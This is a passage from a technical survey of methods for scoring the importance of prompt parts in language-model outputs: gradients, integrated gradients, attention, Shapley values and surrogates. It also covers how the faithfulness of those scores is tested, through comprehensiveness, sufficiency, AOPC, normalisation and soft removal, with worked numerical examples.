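The ensemble took 0.0044 seconds to score 1,000 responses and USE took 23 seconds, but generating the responses took 30 minutes, so most of the time that could be saved comes from avoiding resampling. The ensemble can score an individual response without resampling. To score a whole prompt, however, Wu and colleagues averaged the ensemble's scores over all ten responses, and they had too little data to determine how many a tester would need. Their claim that the ensemble can estimate a prompt's consistency without resampling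 is therefore untested.

The results cover small models and responses averaging 53 tokens, with no coding questions. The correlations on user prompts are weaker but more representative of chatbot use, and they may be even weaker for long answers.

Human similarity ratings also suit some purposes better than others. For the prompt "Write a recipe for a unique dessert", people rated the consistency of Mistral's responses at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the USE score was 0.63, perhaps because all the responses were recipes. The human score is more accurate, but low consistency is not a fault when the user wants something original. In medical advice, a small difference can be important. "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" differ by one character, and a rater who saw the dose as a minor detail could give them 4 out of 5, so a tester should compare the doses directly.

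## How parts of the input receive importance scores, and why methods differ

Consistency scores measure how much a model's answers vary, but they don't identify which parts of the prompt produced them. Attribution methods give each part of the prompt an importance score. Sarpong and Commey argue that no method can do this without assumptions. Each method requires decisions about which output to explain, what counts as a part, and what it means for a part to be absent, and different decisions can lead to very different scores for the same answer.

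### The output to be explained

Most methods explain a single number, f. For a language model, f is usually the log-probability of a response that the model has already given. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, for example, use this quantity, which is a sum over the response's tokens:

f = ln P(r | p) = Σₜ ln P(rₜ | p, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

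Here p is the prompt and rₜ is token t of the response. To test an altered prompt, the tester runs the model once on that prompt followed by the original response, and records the probability the model assigns to each response token.

Because f is a sum, most methods below let a tester add up a prompt token's scores over the tokens of a long answer. Suppose "Australia" scores 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 3.0 for the four words of "The capital is Canberra". The sum is 3.2 and the mean is 0.8. If the model adds six more words that don't depend on "Australia", the sum stays at 3.2 but the mean falls to 0.32. Effects can cancel in a sum, though. A prompt token that adds 2 to one answer token and takes 2 from another gets a total of 0. Adding absolute values gives 4, but the score no longer shows direction.

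The earlier part of the answer is also an input. If an answer names Canberra twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, so the prompt receives a low importance score for the second. A tester who scores inputs only for the last sentence of a long answer may wrongly conclude that the prompt hardly mattered.

### Gradients

Each token enters the model as an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. The gradient shows how f would respond to a tiny change in that vector:

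gradient: gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

input times gradient: xᵢ · gᵢ

The gradient for one token is a vector, so testers must reduce it to one number. Many use its length, which is never negative, so it can't show whether the token raised or lowered f. Input-times-gradient multiplies the embedding and the gradient entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives a signed estimate of how much f would fall if the embedding were set to zero, and the estimate is exact if f is linear.

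Both methods need the model's weights. They use little compute, since they take one forward pass and one backward pass, but scoring each answer token separately takes one backward pass per token.

The gradient can be small even for an input that strongly affects the output. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises f from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, so the gradient there is only 0.034. Similarly, when a model gives its answer a probability near 1, tiny changes to any word can have almost no effect, even if that word determined the answer.

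### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the example above gets a score of 0.993, which is the whole change in f. Software approximates the integral, usually with 20 to 300 steps, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Ten evenly spaced steps would give 0.983 in this example.

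The exact scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. A tester can use this property to check the approximate scores. If their sum is far from f(x) − f(x′), the approximation used too few steps.

The scores depend on the baseline, which stands for the absence of information. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from the baseline. Input-times-gradient gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is 1.

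Text has no obvious baseline. Testers use a vector of zeros, an average embedding or the embedding of a padding token, which software uses to fill unused space. The line from any of these to the real prompt passes through vectors that match no word, so the model was not trained on such inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline can reverse the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

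### Attention weights and value zeroing

Language models have a built-in set of numbers that resemble importance scores. In each layer, units called attention heads combine information from different tokens. Every token has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For the token at position i, a head computes:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. The attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. Reading them takes one forward pass and access to the model's internals.

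An attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector one head mixes in, which is different from the token's effect on the answer. A large weight on a short vector contributes little. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely. In later layers, each position already contains information from other tokens, so a weight on a position doesn't measure the use of its original token alone.

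A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 attention weights for every pair of tokens, so testers need a way to combine them. Attention rollout averages each layer's weights over its heads, mixes in the identity matrix to represent the part of each vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers, but it still ignores the value vectors.

Value zeroing takes them into account. It replaces token j's value vector with zeros, leaves the attention weights as they are, and recomputes the layer's output for every token i:

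score = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ without vⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at position i after the layer, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the example above, zeroing the longer vector would change the head's output more, even though its weight is smaller. The method takes about as much compute as one forward pass per token. It measures the effect on hidden states, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer would change.

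### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. According to Shilpika and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention often correlates weakly with other importance measures, and that very different attention weights can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Sarpong and Commey, Wiegreffe and Pinter treated attention as one possible explanation, without claiming it was the only one, and proposed testing whether a given attention pattern is plausible for the model.

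The disagreement was partly about whether an explanation has to be unique. If many sets of weights produce the same prediction, no single set is the only possible explanation, but the set the model used may still describe the computation it carried out.

Later research helps explain why such different weights can give the same result. If two tokens have identical value vectors, moving attention from one to the other doesn't change the output. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, describe two ways to train a model so that its hidden states differ more: penalising hidden states that point in similar directions, and keeping each hidden state close to the embedding of its own word. Earlier studies had found that both make attention a more faithful explanation. Jukić and colleagues found that they usually also make other attribution methods agree more. In a small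 recurrent network, the directional penalty raised the average correlation between methods from 0.52 to 0.98 on question classification, but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 on film reviews.

This suggests that attention can be informative in models trained to keep tokens distinct, but someone explaining an existing language model usually can't retrain it. Recurrent networks with a single attention layer are also much simpler than current models. Sarpong and Commey consider the dispute unsettled and describe attention as at best a partial attribution.

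### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures how much f changes when a tester removes one part and keeps everything else:

LOOᵢ = f(all parts) − f(all parts except i)

Leave-one-out scoring, which removes one part of the input at a time, needs n + 1 forward passes for n parts. It uses only the probability of a fixed response, so it doesn't need gradients. If an interface doesn't report that probability, the tester has to generate new answers and count how often they match the original, which takes many more passes.

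Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical prompt, so some testers replace it instead. Shilpika and colleagues average over every possible replacement. Their score for a prompt token is:

A = ln [ P(r | p) / Σ_w B(w) P(r | p with w in its place) ]

B(w) is the probability the model assigns to token w in that position, given the rest of the prompt. Suppose "Australia" and "Austria" each have a probability of 0.5, and the response "Canberra" has a probability of 0.9 with "Australia" in the prompt and 0.01 with "Austria". The average probability of "Canberra" is 0.455, so "Australia" scores ln(0.9 / 0.455) = 0.68.

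A negative score means that typical replacements would make the response more likely. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a confused answer to a prompt that began with "Passage", a word its tokenizer splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model preferred "entence" in its place. When Shilpika and colleagues changed the word to "Sentence", the answer became coherent, and the nonsense word "Passentence" worked equally well.

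This score is low for any predictable token, even if the response depends heavily on it. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99% certain, the average is at least 0.99 × P(r | p), so the score can't exceed ln(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.01. The method also takes a lot of compute because it tries the whole vocabulary at every position. A 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens require 2 million versions of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues tested only seven prompts, on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

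### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the parts of a prompt one at a time in a random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in f when it arrives:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of other parts, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly those parts arrive before i.

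Shapley values are the only scores with all of the following properties:

- They add up to the difference between f with every part and f with none.
- Two parts that always have the same effect get the same score.
- A part that never changes f gets 0.
- If f is the sum of two functions, each part's score is the sum of its scores for those functions.

Exact computation needs 2ⁿ forward passes for n documents. That is 1,024 passes for 10 documents and more than a million for 20, so testers usually sample random orders instead.

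The formula doesn't define f(S) when some parts are missing. A method can replace the missing parts with a baseline, or average f over what would plausibly appear there, given the parts that remain. Suppose document B is an exact copy of document A and the model reads only A, which raises f by 4. With a baseline, A gets 4 and B gets 0. With plausible replacements, each gets 2, because seeing B reveals what A contains. Baseline scores therefore describe what the model uses, while scores from plausible replacements describe which documents contain the information.

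### Linear surrogates

A tester can also remove random combinations of parts, record f each time, and fit a simple equation to the results:

f ≈ c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wᵢ is that part's score. The best-known version, LIME, gives more influence to combinations that resemble the original input and can add a penalty that favours explanations with few parts. ContextCite applies the idea to documents. Each combination takes one forward pass, so the tester can control the amount of compute by choosing how many combinations to run.

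Another version, KernelSHAP, weights the combinations so that a fit to all 2ⁿ of them gives exactly the Shapley values. Equal weights generally give different scores. Suppose f is 4 when at least one of three documents is present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 4/3 each, which sum to 4. An equally weighted surrogate gives each document 1, because f averages 4 when the document is present and 3 when it is absent.

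The main methods compare as follows, for a prompt with n parts:

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient | Effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in f between a baseline and the input | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
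| Attention weights | How much of a value vector a head mixes in | Model internals | One forward pass |
| Value zeroing | Change in hidden states without one value vector | Model internals | About n forward passes |
| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one part from the full prompt | Probability of a fixed response | n + 1 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | Average effect of adding a part, over all orders | Probability of a fixed response | 2ⁿ forward passes |
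| Linear surrogate | Effect of a part in the best-fitting linear equation | Probability of a fixed response | One forward pass per combination |

### When two documents state the same answer

Suppose documents A and B each state the answer to a question. The response has a log-probability of −5 with neither document and −1 with either or both.

Leave-one-out gives each document a score of −1 − (−1) = 0, because the other document still supplies the answer. The Shapley value gives each document 2, because adding it first raises f by 4 and adding it second raises f by 0. An unpenalised linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations also gives each document 2, because f averages −1 with the document present and (−5 − 1) / 2 = −3 without it.

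The surrogate doesn't fit these data well. Its equation is −4 + 2z_A + 2z_B, which predicts −4 with neither document, −2 with only A, −2 with only B and 0 with both, instead of −5, −1, −1 and −1. Its scores also depend on which combinations the tester draws. If the sample leaves out the case with only B, the best fit gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 0. If it leaves out the case with neither document, both score 0.

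Now suppose instead that the model needs both documents, perhaps because each contains half of the answer. The log-probability is −1 with both and −5 otherwise. Each document gets these scores:

| Method | Either document is enough | Both documents are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 4 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 |
| Linear surrogate, all four combinations | 2 | 2 |

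The table's results for the gradient methods are based on letting each document be partly present, in amounts a and b between 0 and 1. The function is f = −5 + 4(a + b − ab) in the first case and f = −5 + 4ab in the second, with a baseline of zero.

Leave-one-out shows whether the answer would change if a document were removed, but when two documents duplicate each other, it suggests that neither mattered. The Shapley value shows that both contributed, but it gives the same scores whether the documents duplicate or complete each other. A tester who needs to distinguish these two cases has to look at the four values of f directly.

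### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one said that raw scores from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons.

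For example, two methods might give these scores to the words of "The plot was not bad":

| | not | bad | plot | was | The |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Method 2 | 0.40 | −0.45 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Ranking the words by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, gives:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | Share of the top k words that appear in both lists | 1 |
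| Rank agreement, k = 2 | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement, k = 2 | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 2 | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ over all five words | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order | 0.8 |

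The choice of k can determine whether two methods appear to agree. In this example, feature agreement is 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 and 0.67 for k = 3. It is always 1 when k equals the number of words. Two random rankings of n words share k/n of their top k words on average, so a fixed k makes methods appear to agree more on short texts. With k = 11, random rankings would share an average of 25% of their top words in a 44-word text and 73% in a 15-word text.

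Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) studied this effect in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, using six methods on DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained to classify pairs of sentences. Their agreement score divides k by the number of different words across all the top-k lists, so two methods that share no words score k / 2k = 0.5. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, especially for small k. Pairs that included integrated gradients or input-times-gradient agreed least, but their agreement rose with k.

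Kamp and colleagues then let k, the number of words counted, vary by including a word only if its score was above average and higher than those of its neighbours. This improved agreement for integrated gradients and input-times-gradient over a small fixed k, but not over any fixed k above 5. Part of the improvement may come from longer lists, since the variable rule selected an average of 7.3 words for integrated gradients, compared with the fixed 4 in the main comparison.

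How much two methods appear to agree also depends on which correlation is used. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that the methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. In an example from Jukić and colleagues, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence, but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43 and Pearson's r is 0.99.

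Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r over Kendall's τ, partly because r was consistently higher in their tests. That is weak evidence, since the two statistics have different scales. For normally distributed scores, an r of 0.47 corresponds to a τ of about 0.31. They compared DeepLIFT and GradSHAP, two methods that measure the input against baselines, on a recurrent network. On short film-review sentences, r was 0.47 and τ was 0.30, so the difference in scale can explain the gap. On full reviews, r was 0.59, which would imply a τ of 0.40, but τ was 0.29. Small differences among unimportant words may explain that larger gap. Pearson's r has the opposite weakness, because one word with a very high score can hide disagreement about all the others.

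### Whether disagreement means that a method is wrong

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of features for a decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. On this view, low agreement makes attribution scores unreliable in practice, especially because users have no good way to choose between conflicting scores. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses the data scientists either relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

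Sarpong and Commey reply that methods often compute different quantities, so agreement between them would be strange. They consider disagreement informative about the model only when both methods use the same output, features, baseline and definition of absence. The tester should also check that neither result is a poor approximation.

The two-document example supports their reply. Leave-one-out gives 0 and the Shapley value gives 2, and both are correct, so there is no single true ranking. But their reply doesn't justify every disagreement. GradSHAP averages integrated gradients over several baselines, so it should give similar results to integrated gradients with a single baseline. Jukić and colleagues found a Kendall's τ between the two of 0.62 to 0.70 for the recurrent network, but only 0.29 to 0.42 for DistilBERT. The cause could be the baselines or sampling error, and their test doesn't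 distinguish between them. Either way, the ranking a user gets can depend substantially on which of the two methods they pick.

High agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. DeepLIFT and a variant called DeepSHAP had a τ of 1 on the recurrent network, but methods this similar will share errors, so their agreement adds almost no evidence of faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree on them. This could spare users conflicting explanations, but it would also make disagreement less useful as a warning sign.

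### An impossibility result

Users often read more into a score than it can support. For methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Linear here means that if f is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

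Scores that satisfy completeness can be identical for models that respond differently to small changes in the input. For example, suppose two models each take a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model 2 rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Under completeness, the input's score is f(1) − f(0) = 1 in both models, even though increasing the input slightly would raise the output of Model 1 and lower that of Model 2. The gradients at x = 1 show this difference, since they are 1 for Model 1 and −2 for Model 2.

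Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a statistical test between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first behaviour when the second is true. A user who ignores the scores and rejects at random with probability q has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q, so the two add up to 1. The theorem implies that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

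The result depends on several assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, or at least take more than a few values.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of many straight segments, which ordinary neural networks can represent.
- The guarantee must hold for every model in that class, including the worst case.

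The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores, and it would apply even if every complete and linear method agreed. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested methods on eight datasets of tables and images, and found failures that didn't depend on the worst case.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a document that is either present or absent, because such a feature has only two values, but similar mistakes are still possible. Suppose document A raises f by 2 on its own but lowers it by 2 when document B is present. Its Shapley value is 0, although removing it from the full prompt would raise f by 2. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival results.

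*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, under which equally good models can rank the same features differently. This matters most to people who retrain their models, since an explanation of one version may not hold for the next. It matters less to someone explaining a single answer from a model with fixed weights.

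Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define what they want to know, then query the model repeatedly to find out. Someone who wants to know whether an answer depends on a document can remove that document and run the model again. To find out whether another document could replace it, they would need to remove both documents.

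## Testing importance scores by removing parts of the input

Attribution methods can give different scores for the same answer, so testers need to check the scores against the model's behaviour. Most use ablation, which means removing parts of the input and seeing how the output changes. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output most, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should change it least. This check works for any attribution method because it needs only the scores and the model's output on altered inputs.

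### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues set out the two standard measures in *ERASER* (2020), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. If f(x) is the model's output for the full input and T is the set of the k highest-scored tokens, then:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone)

The output f is usually the probability of the original answer. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the answer depended on the chosen tokens, and low sufficiency is good because it means those tokens alone preserve the answer.

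For example, suppose a classifier reads the four-token review "brilliant superb funny hilarious". Its score for "positive" is 0.7 if "brilliant" or "superb" is present, plus 0.3 if "funny" or "hilarious" is present, so the full review scores 1. Two attribution methods give these importance scores:

| | brilliant | superb | funny | hilarious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
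| Method B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With k = 2, Method A selects "brilliant" and "superb". Removing them lowers the output to 0.3, so comprehensiveness is 0.7. Keeping only them gives an output of 0.7, so sufficiency is 0.3. Method B selects "brilliant" and "funny". Removing them doesn't change the output, because "superb" and "hilarious" substitute for them, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only them doesn't change the output either, so sufficiency is also 0. Method B therefore has the best possible sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness.

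The pattern reverses for a classifier that needs both words of a pair:

| | Either word is enough: comprehensiveness | Either word is enough: sufficiency | Both words are necessary: comprehensiveness | Both words are necessary: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Method B's comprehensiveness is 0 because its top words had substitutes, like the two documents that each state the answer, so those words may still have been important. The same importance scores can look excellent or useless depending on which of the two measures a tester reports.

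Papers differ in what they call these measures and in whether a higher score is better, so anyone comparing published figures has to check the formulas first. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses the terms "disruption" and "recovery". *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reverses the definitions, measuring sufficiency by removing the top tokens and comprehensiveness by removing everything else. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.

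### Averaging over many removals

The choice of k is arbitrary, so many testers remove tokens one by one and average the results. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) for an input of N tokens is:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i tokens in the order)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the highest-scored tokens are removed first, and sufficiency as the AOPC when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first. Suppose a model's output is the sum of contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from four tokens. Removing them in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is the average drop, 0.75. Removing them in reverse order lowers it by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, so sufficiency is 0.50.

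Deletion and insertion curves contain much the same information as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so reporting all four doesn't add two independent tests. A deletion curve plots the output as the tester removes tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and plots the output as the tester adds tokens in the same order, and a large area is good. If the tester uses the same replacement for missing tokens and averages over the same steps, the area under the deletion curve is f(x) minus comprehensiveness, or 0.25 in the example, and the area under the insertion curve is f(x) minus sufficiency, or 0.50.

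### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged. Infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues (2019), also tests their size. It compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs. When the tester removes whole tokens, the formula is:

infidelity = average over removed sets R of ( Σ_{i in R} φᵢ − [f(x) − f(x without R)] )²

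Here φᵢ is token i's score. A value of 0 means every prediction was exact. The general version also allows other changes, such as adding noise to the embeddings.

The result depends on which sets of words the tester removes, and each method does best on the kind of removal it was designed to measure. For the classifier that needs only one word of each pair, the Shapley values are 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, while leave-one-out gives every word 0. If the test removes one random word, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.07. If it removes one of the two pairs at random, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and leave-one-out has 0.29.

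Sarpong and Commey note that, for a given distribution of changes, a least-squares fit to those changes has the lowest possible infidelity. A linear surrogate fitted to the tester's own removals would therefore have the best score by construction, whether or not it describes the model well in other cases.

### Inputs unlike the training data

In all these tests, a change in output counts as a sign that the removed tokens mattered. But text with words missing is unlike most of the model's training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. For example, deleting "or" from "Answer yes or no" might lower the probability of "yes" by making the instruction harder to parse. Any method that gave "or" a high importance score would then do better on comprehensiveness.

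The test depends on the model processing the remaining words as it did in the original prompt, even if the altered prompt looks like nonsense to a person. This is hard to check, so testers try to limit the disruption by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* replaces token embeddings with zero vectors, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces tokens with whitespace. Edin and colleagues use the mask token, a placeholder that BERT and similar models learned to fill in during pretraining. GPT-2 has no mask token, so for that model they use the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text.

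The choice of replacement can also favour some attribution methods. Edin and colleagues test integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out with the same replacement they use to compute those methods' scores. Attention and input-times-gradient don't use a replacement, so the test can't favour them in this way.

It helps to compare the result with that of removing the same number of random tokens, which also damages the text. This control is imperfect because removing three nouns may disrupt a model's output more than removing three random words, even if the nouns were irrelevant to the answer.

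Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a more thorough remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute importance scores for the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-scored tokens, such as the top 30%, in every example.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Compare this with a model trained after random removal of the same share.

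The new model is trained on altered inputs, so they are no longer outside its training distribution. If removing the highest-scoring tokens lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, this suggests that those tokens were informative. A companion test, Keep and Retrain (KAR), keeps the highest-scoring tokens and removes the rest.

However, retraining changes what the test measures. If "brilliant" is missing from the training data, the new model can learn to use "superb" instead, and its accuracy may not fall even though the original model relied on "brilliant". Retraining also takes too much compute to be practical for large models. Testing eight methods at nine levels of removal takes 72 training runs, plus those for the random baselines. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that ROAR and KAR ranked methods in the same order as its other tests, with its own method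 first, but does not give the numbers.

Tests on generated text can fail in the opposite direction, because a model may reproduce the text from memory after the tester removes the evidence. In a test on biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* removes selected sentences from the prompt, generates new text, and uses an entailment model to check whether the new text still supports the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for every attribution method, which the paper attributes to the model's stored knowledge. A small change after removal therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't use the removed sentence when it first wrote the answer.

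### AOPC has a different range for each model

Edin and colleagues show that AOPC also depends on how a model combines its inputs. They use four small models with four binary inputs, a to d, which all output 1 when every input is present. Trying every removal order gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any set of scores could achieve:

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.1c + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.75 |
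| 0.1b + 0.7c + 0.2d | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(a and b) + 0.3(c and d) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The top two models are linear, so the true contribution of each input is known. Perfectly faithful scores get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one and 0.90 for the other, only because the latter relies mainly on a single input. The highest possible AOPC for the "or" model is 0.60, while every order of removing inputs gives the "and" model a higher value than that.

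Real models differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the score between the two limits:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

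The printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator, but the algorithm subtracts the lowest. With the algorithm's version, perfect comprehensiveness becomes 1 for both linear models. A comprehensiveness of 0.60 becomes 0.40 for the first linear model and 1 for the "or" model.

Finding the limits takes much more compute than calculating AOPC, which needs N forward passes on altered inputs. An exhaustive search goes through N! orders, which is 479 million for 12 tokens. Many orders pass through the same subsets, so a tester who stores the results needs to run at most 2¹² = 4,096 different inputs, but that number doubles with each additional token. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the B most promising orders at each step and takes about B × N² passes.

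With B = 5, an input of 100 tokens takes about 50,000 passes. This took around a minute for BERT, which has 110 million parameters. A 512-token input took about ten minutes. If the time grows in proportion to model size, as Edin and colleagues expect, a 512-token input would take about 12 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. Models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles, needed B = 1,000. The tester can reuse the limits for every attribution method applied to the same model and inputs.

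Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compared unnormalised AOPC across models. They didn't rerun those studies. Instead they tested eight attribution methods on twelve BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, and used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings before and after normalisation:

| Dataset | Ranking of models: comprehensiveness | Ranking of models: sufficiency | Ranking of methods: comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods: sufficiency |
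|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods within a model, but often changed the ranking of models. Published claims that one model is easier to explain than another therefore need checking. Claims that one method outperforms another on the same model are less likely to be overturned. Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, the best attribution method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews.

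Normalisation doesn't make the altered inputs more natural. The highest AOPC comes from whichever removal order damages the output most, even if it does so by producing text that confuses the model. An NAOPC of 1 therefore means that no order scores higher on this test, which doesn't guarantee perfect faithfulness.

### Soft removal

AOPC and the original comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order of the scores. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, proposed versions that use their size and are meant to avoid the abrupt removal of a fixed set of tokens. These are Soft-NS, for normalised soft sufficiency, and Soft-NC, for normalised soft comprehensiveness. Each token needs a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the test works as follows:

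1. To measure sufficiency, keep each token with probability sᵢ and replace its embedding with zeros otherwise.
2. To measure comprehensiveness, keep each token with probability 1 − sᵢ instead.
3. Compare the model's next-token probabilities p′ with the original probabilities p.
4. Divide by the change that occurs when every embedding is zero, and average over several random draws.

The measure of change is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens:

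H = (1/√2) × √( Σᵥ (√pᵥ − √p′ᵥ)² )

Let D₀ be the distance for the all-zero input, and D_keep and D_remove the distances for the inputs in steps 1 and 2. Then:

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

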